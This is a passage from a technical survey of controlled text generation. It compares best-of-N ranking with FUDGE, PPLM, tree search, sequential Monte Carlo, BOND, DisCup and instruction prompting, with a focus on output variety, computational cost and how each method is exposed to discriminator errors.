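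Krishna and colleagues also used beam search in their human evaluation, and did not test plain ranking with people. English teachers and writers compared RankGen's beam-search texts with single top-p samples for 200 openings, and the majority preferred RankGen's text in 74.5% of cases. Of the reasons they gave for preferring RankGen, 81% concerned how well the text fitted the opening, 3.1% grammar and 4.7% repetition. The ranker mostly improved relevance, which is consistent with the good result for simply counting shared words.

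### Variety for one prompt

Selection reduces the variety of the text users receive when they run the same prompt repeatedly, but not the variety of the pool of samples it chooses from.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 different texts for a prompt, all equally likely, and 200 of them are positive. The effective number of texts, 1/Σ q(x)², is then 1,000 before selection. A perfect yes-or-no discriminator picks at random among the positive texts in the pool. A graded one also ranks the positive texts by strength. If every score is different, the density N u^(N−1) from earlier gives

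effective number after selection ≈ 1,000 × (2N − 1)/N²

Both discriminators have the same accuracy, but they leave very different amounts of variety:

| N | Positive texts returned | Effective number, yes-or-no score | Effective number, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 36% | 862 | 750 |
| 4 | 59% | 512 | 438 |
| 16 | 97% | 212 | 121 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 200 | 31 |

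With the yes-or-no score, variety never falls below the 200 positive texts. With the graded score, raising N from 16 to 64 adds less than three percentage points of accuracy and removes three-quarters of the remaining variety. Threshold filtering, which stops ranking once a text is positive enough, is therefore a better choice for someone who only needs positive text.

Real generators produce some texts more often than others, so selecting from a few samples can increase variety by making rarer texts more common. In the noodle-bar example, the effective number of texts is 2.2 without selection, 2.3 for best-of-5 and 1.01 for best-of-50.

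### Variety across prompts

A company that answers a thousand different questions once each may care more about variety across prompts. If variety means the average squared distance of the texts' embeddings from their overall mean, it splits exactly into two parts:

total variety = average variety within a prompt + variety between the prompts' averages

Variety between prompts is usually large, because answers about tax law and answers about tomatoes differ greatly under any selection rule. Suppose it is 9 and the variety within prompts is 1. If selection removes 90% of the variety within prompts, the total only falls from 10 to 9.1. Selection can also reduce the variety between prompts, for instance if a reward model always gives higher scores to answers that open with the same compliment.

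Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, measured variety across prompts for best-of-2 using the type-token ratio, which is Dist-1 computed over all the outputs together. The ratio rose by about 3% in both tests with Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 4% and 6% in the two tests with Phi-3-mini. They conclude that selection preserves this kind of variety and sometimes increases it, but two small rises and two small falls are weak support.

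The generators also added a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words that lets a program recognise the text later. Verma and colleagues suggest that the watermark's own randomness helps keep the vocabulary varied, so text without a watermark might behave differently. Selection at N = 2 is also very mild. It makes no text more than twice as probable, and its KL divergence from the generator is at most 0.19 nats. Even the graded score in the table above leaves three-quarters of the variety at N = 2, and a word count across many prompts could easily miss a loss of that size.

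### Larger pools and reinforcement learning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison at larger N. The researchers fine-tuned models to summarise Reddit posts, then used a reward model both to rank the fine-tuned models' samples and to train those models further by reinforcement learning. They measured variety for one prompt by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and comparing summaries of the same post. For variety across prompts, they compared one summary of each post.

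The table shows their results for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model. Word variety is Dist-n corrected for length, and variety of meaning is the average distance between embeddings.

| Measure | Fine-tuned model | Best-of-64 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, same post | 0.79 | not measured | 0.07 |
| Meaning, same post | 0.45 | not measured | 0.06 |
| Words, across posts | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
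| Meaning, across posts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Reinforcement learning removed 87% of the variety in meaning among outputs for a single post, yet it scored the same as the fine-tuned model on variety across posts. Best-of-64's good scores across posts are therefore almost no evidence of its variety for a single post, which was not measured. Best-of-16 with another model, LLaMA 7B, also had about as much variety across posts as the fine-tuned model, or more, but its variety for a single post was not measured either.

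That gap matters because the calculation above suggests that best-of-64 could lose a lot of variety too. Measuring variety directly with 16 winners from pools of 64 would take 1,024 samples per post. It would take fewer samples to score one pool of a few hundred, then weight each pair of samples by the chance that two runs of best-of-N would return it.

Ranking probably still does less damage than training, because it treats each prompt separately, whereas training on some prompts changes the answers to all of them. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that once reinforcement learning had narrowed a model's answers to questions it had solved, the model also gave fewer different answers than the original model to unsolved questions, where new ideas were needed.

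Selection also isn't limited by what the generator's parameters can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this limit with toy models that predict each token only from the one before. The ideal result was the original distribution restricted to valid texts. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty made 99.6% of the output valid, but the output distribution was 0.70 away from the ideal on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The closest model of the same type was still 0.36 away. Rejection sampling with a perfect check would reach the ideal exactly.

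More variety isn't always better, because some of it comes from mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measure the average embedding distance among all of a model's outputs, then among only the correct ones. The difference between the two figures comes from the variety of errors, while a fall in the second shows that the correct outputs have become less varied.

In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), the best score among 30 candidates rose with the number of distinct candidates that were competent. The models were tested on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The original model produced an average of 4.04 distinct candidates per pool, of which only 0.88 were competent, and its best-of-30 score was 0.423. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model produced fewer distinct candidates but slightly more competent ones (1.09), and scored 0.728. A training method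 designed to preserve variety produced 2.44 competent candidates and a score of 0.832.

### Comparing methods over a range of settings

Almost any method can gain quality by giving up variety. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) showed how this had misled research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to fool a discriminator. Many papers had reported that GANs wrote better text than ordinary language models. In one standard test, the training text came from a known model, and output was scored by how improbable it was under that model, so lower scores were better. Four GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at one temperature, but 5.50 and 4.58 at lower ones.

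The lower temperatures hadn't improved the model's writing. At a temperature close to 0, a model repeats a single likely sentence and still gets an excellent score on this test. The paper therefore measured quality and diversity at a series of temperatures and drew a curve for every model. At every level of diversity, the ordinary models gave better quality than nearly all the GANs. One GAN-like method matched them on artificial data but not on real text.

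The same procedure works for attribute control:

1. Choose the setting that controls each method's strength, such as N for best-of-N, λ for a weighted draw, the step size for steering, or β, the weight of the KL penalty, for reinforcement learning.
2. Generate several outputs per prompt at each of a range of settings.
3. Measure attribute accuracy with human raters or an external classifier, and measure variety for one prompt.
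4. Plot accuracy against variety, and compare the methods at equal accuracy. Repeat with a measure of fluency, and report the computation used.

Comparing methods without a sweep over N can be misleading, as the 1,000-text example shows. Suppose another method returns 97% positive texts with an effective number of 100. If we test graded ranking only at N = 64, it looks far less varied, with an effective number of 31. At N = 16, it matches the other method's accuracy and has more variety, with an effective number of 121.

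A sweep is also necessary because a setting may not have the expected effect. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty, which should keep a model close to its varied starting point, reduced both quality and the variety of outputs for a single prompt. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a larger penalty increased variety but somewhat reduced quality. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, changing the temperature didn't make up for lost variety. With 30 candidates each, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.059 lower at its best temperature than the variety-preserving model did at its worst.

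### What perplexity and Dist-n miss

Perplexity is a poor vertical axis for such a plot. In the RankGen test, choosing the sample with the lowest perplexity gave worse text than not choosing at all. Low perplexity is also a weak sign of other qualities. When Verma and colleagues used it to choose among texts with one type of watermark, the average score from a reward model didn't improve. Perplexity is more useful as a limit that excludes extremely improbable texts, many of which are garbled.

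Dist-n has the opposite weakness. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would get an almost perfect score, so a temperature high enough to ruin the text can look like a gain in diversity. Dist-n also doesn't detect when texts repeat an idea in different words, as with the Olmo 3 stories.

Length can also distort these measures. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity when they measured answers to general instructions. They suspect that their measures work better on short texts than on long answers, and note that reinforcement learning had also made the answers longer. A developer comparing ranking with another method should therefore check whether the discriminator favours long texts before attributing a change in Dist-n to diversity.

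### Returning a varied set

If users can see several texts, the program can keep some of the pool's variety. The five highest-scoring texts may be five versions of the same sentence, so the program should choose the texts as a set.

The average distance between texts is a misleading measure of diversity here, as it was in training the city recommender described earlier. Suppose four texts form two pairs of duplicates, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. If distance is 1 minus similarity, their average distance is 0.67. Four different texts with a similarity of 0.4 to one another are clearly more varied, but their average distance is only 0.60.

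The volume-based measure that Chen and colleagues used instead avoids this problem. It is the determinant of the table of similarities, which equals the squared volume. For the two pairs of duplicates, the determinant is 0, and for the four different texts it is 0.48. Multiplying each embedding by the text's quality brings both aims into one number. For two texts with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, this gives

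determinant = q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

Suppose two candidate sentences praise the broth in almost the same words. Each has a score of 0.9, and their similarity to each other is 0.95. A third sentence praises the staff, with a score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.3 to each of the others. The two broth sentences together have a determinant of 0.06, while the staff sentence paired with either broth sentence has a determinant of 0.36, so the program returns the staff sentence and one broth sentence.

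Chen and colleagues apply the determinant during training, but a program can also apply it to a finished pool of texts. Checking every set of five from 100 candidates would require computing about 75 million determinants. A practical shortcut starts with the highest-scoring text and repeatedly adds the one that makes the determinant largest. The program should remove low-scoring and garbled texts first, because nonsense also differs greatly from the other texts.

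A simpler method could cluster similar texts and keep the one the discriminator scores highest in each group. Shi and colleagues clustered answers this way, but kept the most probable answer from each group.

When a user sees only one text, choosing it partly at random preserves variety between runs. Sriraman and Block propose returning a random text from the top tenth of a large pool. In the 1,000-text example, this leaves an effective number of about 100 texts, however large the pool is, while best-of-64 leaves 31.

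### Controlling the share of outputs with an attribute

Developers sometimes want only a certain share of outputs to have an attribute. They may want half of a generator's invented scientists to be women, or want its answers to reflect a real division of opinion. Best-of-N makes such goals harder to reach. Ranking can turn a slight preference for "happy" over "glad" into a near-certainty, as preference tuning does in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If the generator uses the two words equally often and the reward model scores "happy" slightly higher, best-of-4 returns "happy" in 94% of cases and best-of-10 in 99.9%.

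Controlling the share directly is called distributional control. With a yes-or-no discriminator, a base rate p and a target share t, it takes only a few steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If it is below t, sample until a text has the attribute.
3. Otherwise, sample until a text lacks it.

With a perfect discriminator, the output has exactly the target share, and the relative probabilities within each group stay as they were. Of all distributions with that share, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the generator. The average number of draws is

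t/p + (1 − t)/(1 − p)

With a base rate of 10% and a target of 50%, this takes 5.6 draws on average and produces a divergence of 0.51 nats. Requiring the attribute every time would take 10 draws on average and produce a divergence of 2.3 nats.

The random draw is meant to return the attribute half the time on every prompt. Tuning N can't replace it, because the result of a given N depends on the prompt's base rate. Best-of-7 returns the attribute 52% of the time when the base rate is 10%, which is close to the target, but 7% of the time when the base rate is 1% and 99% when it is 50%.

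The discriminator's errors change how many of the chosen texts have the attribute. With a base rate of 10%, a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, only 68% of the texts that pass have the attribute, as do 0.6% of those that fail. If a developer wants half the output to have the attribute and chooses a passing text 50% of the time, only 34% will have it. A developer who knows these rates can correct for the errors by choosing a passing text 73% of the time, but even always choosing one gives a share of only 68%. The correction also has to be recalculated for each prompt, because the base rate varies between prompts.

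## Steering during generation or training instead

Steering during generation makes a rare attribute more likely from the start, so it doesn't have to appear by chance. Training reduces computation at run time, because the changed model needs to generate only one sample instead of N. Both methods depend on a discriminator, and they often optimize for its scores more strongly than ranking does. Prompting, which asks the model for the attribute, doesn't need a discriminator.

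### FUDGE: a forecast for every next token

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply Bayes' rule to one token at a time instead of to the whole text:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × p(a | x₁, …, xₜ)

The last factor is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute, given how it begins. The method works as follows:

1. Get the generator's probabilities for the next token and keep the 200 likeliest tokens.
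2. Append each of them to the text so far, and let the discriminator estimate the chance that the finished text will have the attribute.
3. Multiply the two probabilities for each token, rescale the products to add up to 1, and draw one token.
4. Append that token and go back to step 1.

Here is one step for positive sentiment, with the earlier invented probabilities for the word after "the broth was":

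| Next word | Generator | Chance of a positive text | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| hot | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| thin | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| cold | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| purple | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.63, the chance of a positive text before the next word is known. Each step multiplies a token's probability by the chance of a positive text after that token divided by the chance before it, which for "good" is 0.9/0.63. Over a whole text these ratios cancel, except for the first denominator, p(a), and the last numerator, p(a | x). The text's probability is then p(x) p(a | x)/p(a), which equals p(x | a). With a perfect discriminator, and ignoring the cut at 200 tokens, a single pass therefore samples from the same distribution as rejection sampling, which needs 1/p draws.

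An ordinary classifier can't make these forecasts, because it scores only the words already there. Yang and Klein train theirs on every prefix of each text, and give each prefix the label of the complete text. One of their examples on the topic of space mentions a "mysterious ship". "Ship" isn't on the topic's word list, but it leads naturally to "Earth", which is.

They tested the method on the seven topics and 20 openings that Dathathri and colleagues had used. A small network learned from 10 million GPT-2 texts to predict whether a given word would come up later, and the program combined its forecasts for the words on the list. Crowd workers then compared FUDGE's texts with those of each alternative:

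| Alternative | On topic | FUDGE on topic | Fluency | FUDGE fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 16% | 78% | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24% | 76% | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Raising the listed words' probabilities | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| Plug and Play steering | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |

Control cost no fluency here, but a harder task was less forgiving. Given the first line of a couplet by Shakespeare, the model had to write a second line with the right rhythm, a rhyme and the end of a sentence. Unchanged GPT-2 failed on all 154 couplets, so ranking would have had little or nothing to choose from. FUDGE succeeded on 44%, while perplexity rose from 44 to 71. (Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time, partly because it didn't recognise his pronunciation.)

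The forecast matters a great deal. Zhang and Song (2022), in *DisCup*, tested a version of FUDGE that used an ordinary sentiment classifier on the unfinished text. From neutral openings, 97% of its texts counted as positive, but their perplexity was 229, compared with 49 for Zhang and Song's own method. Choosing the most positive-looking word at every step soon produces unnatural text.

### PPLM: changing the internal state

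The Plug and Play method, or PPLM, intervenes earlier in the computation. For every token it has processed, a language model stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to predict later tokens. PPLM changes these stored numbers, H, before each new token:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities and the discriminator's score for the attribute.
2. Find the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to H would raise log p(a | H) fastest.
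3. Move H a small step in that direction, and repeat three to ten times.
4. Recompute the next-token probabilities from the changed H and draw a token.

If ΔH is the total change so far, each repetition in step 3 does

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ

where α sets the step size and γ controls how far the program evens out steps of different lengths.

On their own, these steps would soon produce text that scores highly but makes no sense. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalize the KL divergence from the unchanged next-token distribution. They also sample each token from a mix of the changed and unchanged distributions, proportional to (changed probability)^w × (original probability)^(1 − w), with w between 0.8 and 0.95.

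PPLM can reach topics that the generator rarely produces because a change to H affects many related words at once. In a sample steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first word from the list, "laws". Raising only the probabilities of the listed words can't do this. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that shifting the internal state works better than reweighting the output, but FUDGE also reweights the output and did better than PPLM on the same topics. Looking ahead seems to matter more than where the intervention happens. PPLM never succeeded on the couplets, probably because the layer its discriminator takes as input contains little usable information about rhyme and rhythm.

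PPLM is also slow. In Zhang and Song's timings, it took 37.4 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 seconds for plain GPT-2 Large, so 48 ordinary samples could be generated in the time PPLM took for one. If 5% of ordinary samples have the desired attribute, 48 samples have a 91% chance of including at least one that does. PPLM is therefore hard to justify unless the attribute is much rarer than that or the discriminator is too weak to rank a large pool. FUDGE finished the whole topic test in about 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. PPLM also requires full access to the model, while FUDGE needs only the next-token probabilities and a discriminator that splits text into the same tokens.

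### Choosing block by block

A program can also rank short pieces of text, which falls between ranking whole texts and steering single tokens. It samples K continuations of, say, 16 tokens, keeps the one with the highest forecast, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues describe this as a simple form of tree search, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the number of blocks. With K = 4 and 16 blocks, there are 4¹⁶ (about 4 billion) possible paths, but the generator writes only as many tokens as it would for four complete texts.

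Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, first tested this on the length of replies, where the score can't be wrong. Choosing among six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing by blocks did much better than steering by tokens but didn't match ranking complete texts, probably because the scorer was less accurate. The reward model for complete replies agreed with human preferences on 71% of test pairs, while the forecasting model trained from it agreed on only 63%. Longer blocks, up to 32 tokens, also worked better than shorter ones, which fits this explanation because they give the scorer more text to score.

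Block-wise choice saves computation but doesn't postpone overoptimization. If L is the text's length and M the block's, the KL divergence is at most

( log K − (K − 1)/K ) × L/M, with L/M rounded up

For K = 4 and 16 blocks, this is 10.2 nats, which best-of-N would reach only with about 70,000 samples. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four candidates per 16-token block earned a higher reward than best-of-16 on responses of up to 256 tokens. Such strong selection would be expected to raise the reward, so this is weak evidence that the texts were better. Mudgal and colleagues limit their comparisons to less than 10 nats because models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that.

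The method also has practical advantages. Users can start reading after the first block instead of waiting for N finished texts. The same scorer also worked on other generators without retraining, and a developer can change the balance between two attributes at any time. For instance, when selection for helpfulness made replies longer, Mudgal and colleagues added a penalty that held the length steady but made the replies somewhat less helpful.

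### Tree search

Forecasts from a few words are unreliable, so a program can instead try out possible continuations before it commits to a token. Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2022), in *PPL-MCTS*, adapt Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The opening is the root of a tree, and each branch adds a token:

1. Starting at the root, follow the most promising branch until reaching a text that the search hasn't extended yet.
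2. Add branches for its possible next tokens.
3. Continue one branch to the end of the text, or for a few tokens, and score the result with the discriminator.
4. Add this score to the average of every branch on the path.
5. After 50 rounds, output the first token that the search visited most often, then search again for the next one.

The most promising branch in step 1 is the one with the highest value of

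average score + c × p(token | text so far) × √(visits to the parent) / (1 + visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have scored well. The second favours likely tokens that the search has hardly tried, and c sets the balance between the two.

Chaffin and colleagues compared this search with ranking on English reviews, English tweets and French reviews. To save time, they scored unfinished texts in most tests instead of continuing them. The table gives the results for French reviews, with accuracy from an external classifier and human ratings from 1 to 5:

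| Method | Accuracy | Perplexity | Right sentiment | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, beam search | 64% | 3.3 | not rated | not rated |
| Ranking, random samples | 92% | 14.3 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| Tree search | 89% | 5.0 | 4.43 | 4.05 |
| GeDi | 94% | 8.0 | 4.46 | 4.19 |
| PPLM | 79% | 8.3 | 3.74 | 3.12 |

(GeDi steers each token with a small language model trained on labelled text, which rates all possible next tokens at once.)

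Chaffin and colleagues conclude that plain ranking can compete with little computation if the candidates are varied. Ranking 50 random samples matched or beat tree search in accuracy on all three datasets and produced more varied outputs. Beam search produced candidates that were too similar, though its narrow beam of three may have contributed to the poor result.

Ranking did worse in the human ratings. Raters found its reviews the hardest to read and may have judged some neutral because they made little sense. But the raters saw no unselected samples, so the test can't show whether ranking picked the worst texts or most samples were that bad. Chaffin and colleagues also chose each method's sampling temperature to maximize accuracy, not readability. Tree search follows likely tokens in step 1, which protects it from garbled text.

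For a review of 98 tokens, ranking and tree search both run the generator roughly 4,900 times. Ranking calls the discriminator only 50 times, while tree search calls it thousands of times and has to proceed token by token. Continuing each branch for ten tokens before scoring raised accuracy on French reviews from 89% to 95% but required more computation.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Like speculative rejection, sequential Monte Carlo drops weak candidates partway, but it also copies the strong ones, so the pool stays full:

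1. Start M copies of the prompt, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend each text with the generator.
3. Multiply each weight by the text's new forecast divided by its previous one.
4. When a few texts hold most of the weight, draw M texts in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and make the weights equal again.
5. Return the finished text with the highest weight, or draw one by weight.

The forecasts cancel as they do in FUDGE, but here the last factor is the discriminator's score for the complete text. The output therefore approaches p(x | a) with enough copies, even if the forecasts are poor, but a bad forecast can eliminate the best text early when there are few copies. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a refinement that approaches the target gradually through a series of intermediate distributions. Earlier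 work trained extra networks to estimate these distributions for toxicity, review sentiment and filling gaps in text, according to *Sampling for Quality* (2026).

When a program can check the attribute, the method needs no trained discriminator. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, made small models use a particular construction in conversations with learners of English, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". A quick check favours unfinished sentences that already contain "enjoy", and a grammar parser examines the complete sentence. This raised the success rate of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 58% to 98%. A model 140 times larger reached 91% with a detailed prompt and 96% with an extra validation step.

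A base rate of 58% isn't low, however. If it were the same for every prompt, drawing five samples and checking them with the parser would give 98.7% coverage. Steering can help more when a sentence must contain several constructions. The success rate of an earlier method combining fine-tuning and FUDGE fell from 87% with one construction to 50% with six, and McCurdy and colleagues report better results with sequential Monte Carlo. They also had a large model write the checking programs, which extended the method to hundreds of constructions without labelled data.

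### Rewriting a finished text

Another option is to improve a complete text in several rounds. Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, ask a language model to rewrite a sentence, then accept or reject the new version at random. The acceptance probability is

min( 1, exp(E(old) − E(new)) × p(old | new) / p(new | old) )

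E is low when the discriminator finds the wanted style and the meaning is close to the original. The second factor corrects for rewrites that the model proposes more readily in one direction than in the other. (The experiments used an approximation of this factor, because the model too often returned the sentence unchanged.)

Ranking with the same model and scores was competitive with repeated rewriting. When turning informal sentences into formal ones, rewriting scored 0.504 and ranking scored 0.408 on a combined measure of style, meaning and fluency. In the opposite direction, which is easier, they scored almost the same, at 0.382 and 0.385. Both methods used about 100 proposals per sentence in both directions. Rewriting also did better at turning modern English into Shakespeare's, scoring 0.286 to ranking's 0.245, but it had 200 proposals and ranking had only ten. The discriminator that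 guided both methods also measured how well they matched the style, which may have favored the stronger optimizer.

### Moving the effect into the weights

All these methods add work to every output, whereas training does the work in advance. A developer can draw N texts for each of many prompts, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the generator on them with ordinary cross-entropy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this minimizes the KL divergence KL(best-of-N ‖ model). This divergence is large if the model misses any text that best-of-N would return, so the model tends to spread its probability too widely. Minimizing KL(model ‖ best-of-N) has the opposite weakness, since this divergence can be low even if the model produces only a narrow range of good texts.

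BOND trains the model to imitate best-of-N by minimizing a weighted sum of the two divergences. It estimates each text's quantile u from fresh samples of the generator. In a summarization test with N = 8, 16 samples were enough for this estimate. Weighting the divergences equally kept the model close to best-of-8 by both measures and gave about as high a reward as minimizing only the second, narrower one. Fine-tuning on the winners, which uses only the first divergence, gave a lower reward.

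Training with a large N would take a lot of compute, so BOND can also work in rounds, each of which trains the model to imitate best-of-2 from the previous round's model. Two perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-4 from the original model, and ten to best-of-1,024. An attribute with a base rate of 1% would then appear almost every time, with only one sample generated at run time. The real gain is smaller because the imitation is imperfect.

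As the earlier formula implies, imitating best-of-N means optimizing the average of log u. Moving a text from the 1st percentile to the 2nd counts as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th, so the objective mainly rewards avoiding bad texts. Sessa and colleagues suspect that this makes BOND less likely to exploit the reward model. But they acknowledge that best-of-N, which has the same objective, overoptimizes when N is large, so BOND can't be immune.

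*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that one round of imitation is only as good as best-of-N. A developer who can still generate N samples at run time may do better by training the generator specifically for ranking. The generator then learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, much as it does with Chen and colleagues' coverage loss. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that each training step then needs N fresh samples, and proposes replacing them with a BOND model to reduce compute.

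Reinforcement learning trains the generator to make the samples that the reward model scores highly more likely, rather than choosing from a fixed pool. As the samples change during training, they can move far from the original texts and expose faults in the reward model that would never show up in ranking. Dathathri and colleagues tested a GPT-2 that other researchers had trained this way for positive sentiment. An external classifier called 77.8% of its texts positive, but human annotators called only 13.3% positive, and its perplexity was 217. The annotators compared these texts with strongly positive ones, which may have lowered their figure, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

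Training should average out one-off scoring errors, since the model learns patterns across many prompts, but it keeps systematic errors. If a toxicity classifier penalizes African-American English, a generator trained on its scores will learn to avoid the dialect, even on prompts the classifier never scored. A developer who ranks samples can replace a faulty discriminator immediately, but a trained generator has to be retrained.

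### DisCup: training only a prefix

A less drastic option leaves the generator's parameters fixed. In DisCup, Zhang and Song train about ten artificial tokens that the program places before every prompt. These are lists of numbers that needn't correspond to any words. At each position in the training text, the frozen generator proposes its likeliest next tokens, and the discriminator rates each of them. The loss for one position is

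L = −Σ s(c) log q(c) − Σ s′(c) log(1 − q(c))

Here q(c) is the probability of token c with the prefix in place. The weights s are large for tokens that suit the attribute, and the weights s′ are large for tokens that don't. The first sum raises the probability of suitable tokens, and the second lowers the probability of unsuitable ones.

The table compares DisCup with DExperts, which steers each token using two extra models, one fine-tuned on wanted and one on unwanted text. The first two columns give the share of positive texts:

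| Method | Neutral openings | Negative openings | Perplexity | Time for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 60.6 | 2.54 s |
| DisCup | 95.0% | 65.0% | 48.7 | 0.94 s |

At run time, DisCup is thus only about 20% slower than plain GPT-2 Large. Because the generator proposes the tokens, DisCup also avoids copying its training text. With an ordinary prefix trained on film reviews, 70% of the positive texts contained words typical of films, compared with 3% for DisCup. However, DisCup's wording was slightly less varied, and its prefix learns any errors the discriminator makes on unfinished text.

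### When an instruction is enough

Most of these methods come from a time when generators could only continue a text. Current models follow instructions, so the obvious first step is to ask for a positive review. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared the two approaches on a model with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Crowd workers rated from 1 to 10 how well the outputs met each requirement, and one of the researchers provided the human texts:

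| Requirement | Ranking | FUDGE | Instruction | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 6.56 | 7.35 | 7.86 | 7.92 |
| Positive | 7.67 | 7.49 | 8.11 | 8.04 |
| World news | 7.16 | 7.14 | 7.89 | 7.84 |
| Sensational | 6.75 | 7.18 | 7.20 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 6.75 | 6.97 | 7.53 | 7.44 |
| Ironic | 7.12 | not completed | 7.65 | 7.91 |

The instruction, a single plain sentence, came first among the automatic methods every time. Some of its leads were small, and the candidates for ranking came from beam search, which Chaffin and colleagues had found to be a poor source. But the overall pattern is clear, and models have since become much better at following instructions. A separate discriminator is now rarely worth using for sentiment, topic or ordinary style.

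Requirements on exact form were harder to meet. The model wrote exactly five words in 12% of cases when asked to, and ranking did so in 2%. Neither ever produced a text with exactly two verbs. NeuroLogic, a method that completes the text for each possible next token before choosing one, did best at producing the required two or three sentences. Larger models have reduced the problem, and McCurdy and colleagues report that the strongest ones can usually produce a requested grammatical construction.

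An instruction that works only sometimes still reduces the number of samples that ranking needs, because it raises the base rate. For the grammar exercises, a detailed prompt raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 39% to 78%. If these rates applied to every exercise, a program with a reliable checker would need seven samples for 95% coverage with the basic prompt and two with the detailed one.

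A separate scorer is still needed when prompting can't reliably produce the desired attribute. Correctness is the clearest case, because asking a model for the right answer doesn't guarantee one. AlphaCode's prompts asked for correct programs, but it still needed tests to find them. Safety requirements are similar. If an instruction works 99 times in 100, finding the one failure still takes a filter such as the one Ziegler and colleagues built. Reward models also remain useful for preferences that people can express by choosing between two texts but can't easily describe in a prompt. Outputs still need checking when the model is small or the list of requirements is long.

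The table summarizes the trade-offs. Costs are per returned text and leave out training.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per output | Rare attributes | Exposure to discriminator error | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Finished texts | N texts | Weak | Grows with N | Ordinary samples, but can favour garbled ones |
| FUDGE | Token probabilities | 1 text, up to 200 forecasts per token | Strong | At every token | Good on topics, worse on couplets |
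| PPLM | Internal state | Time of about 48 texts | Fairly strong | At every token | Can fall |
| Tree search | Token probabilities | About 50 scored texts per token | Moderate | High, lower if it completes texts | Good in one human test |
| Blocks | Ability to continue a text | K texts | Moderate | Grows with K and the number of blocks | Depends on the forecasts |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Ability to continue a text | M texts | Fairly strong | Mostly the final score, if M is large | Close to the generator's if M is large |
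| BOND, reinforcement learning | Parameters | 1 text | Strong after many rounds | Systematic errors become permanent | Can collapse if training goes too far |
| DisCup | Parameters, which stay fixed | About 1.2 texts | Fairly strong | Stored in the prefix | Slightly less varied |
| Instruction | A prompt | 1 text | Depends on the model | None | Good |
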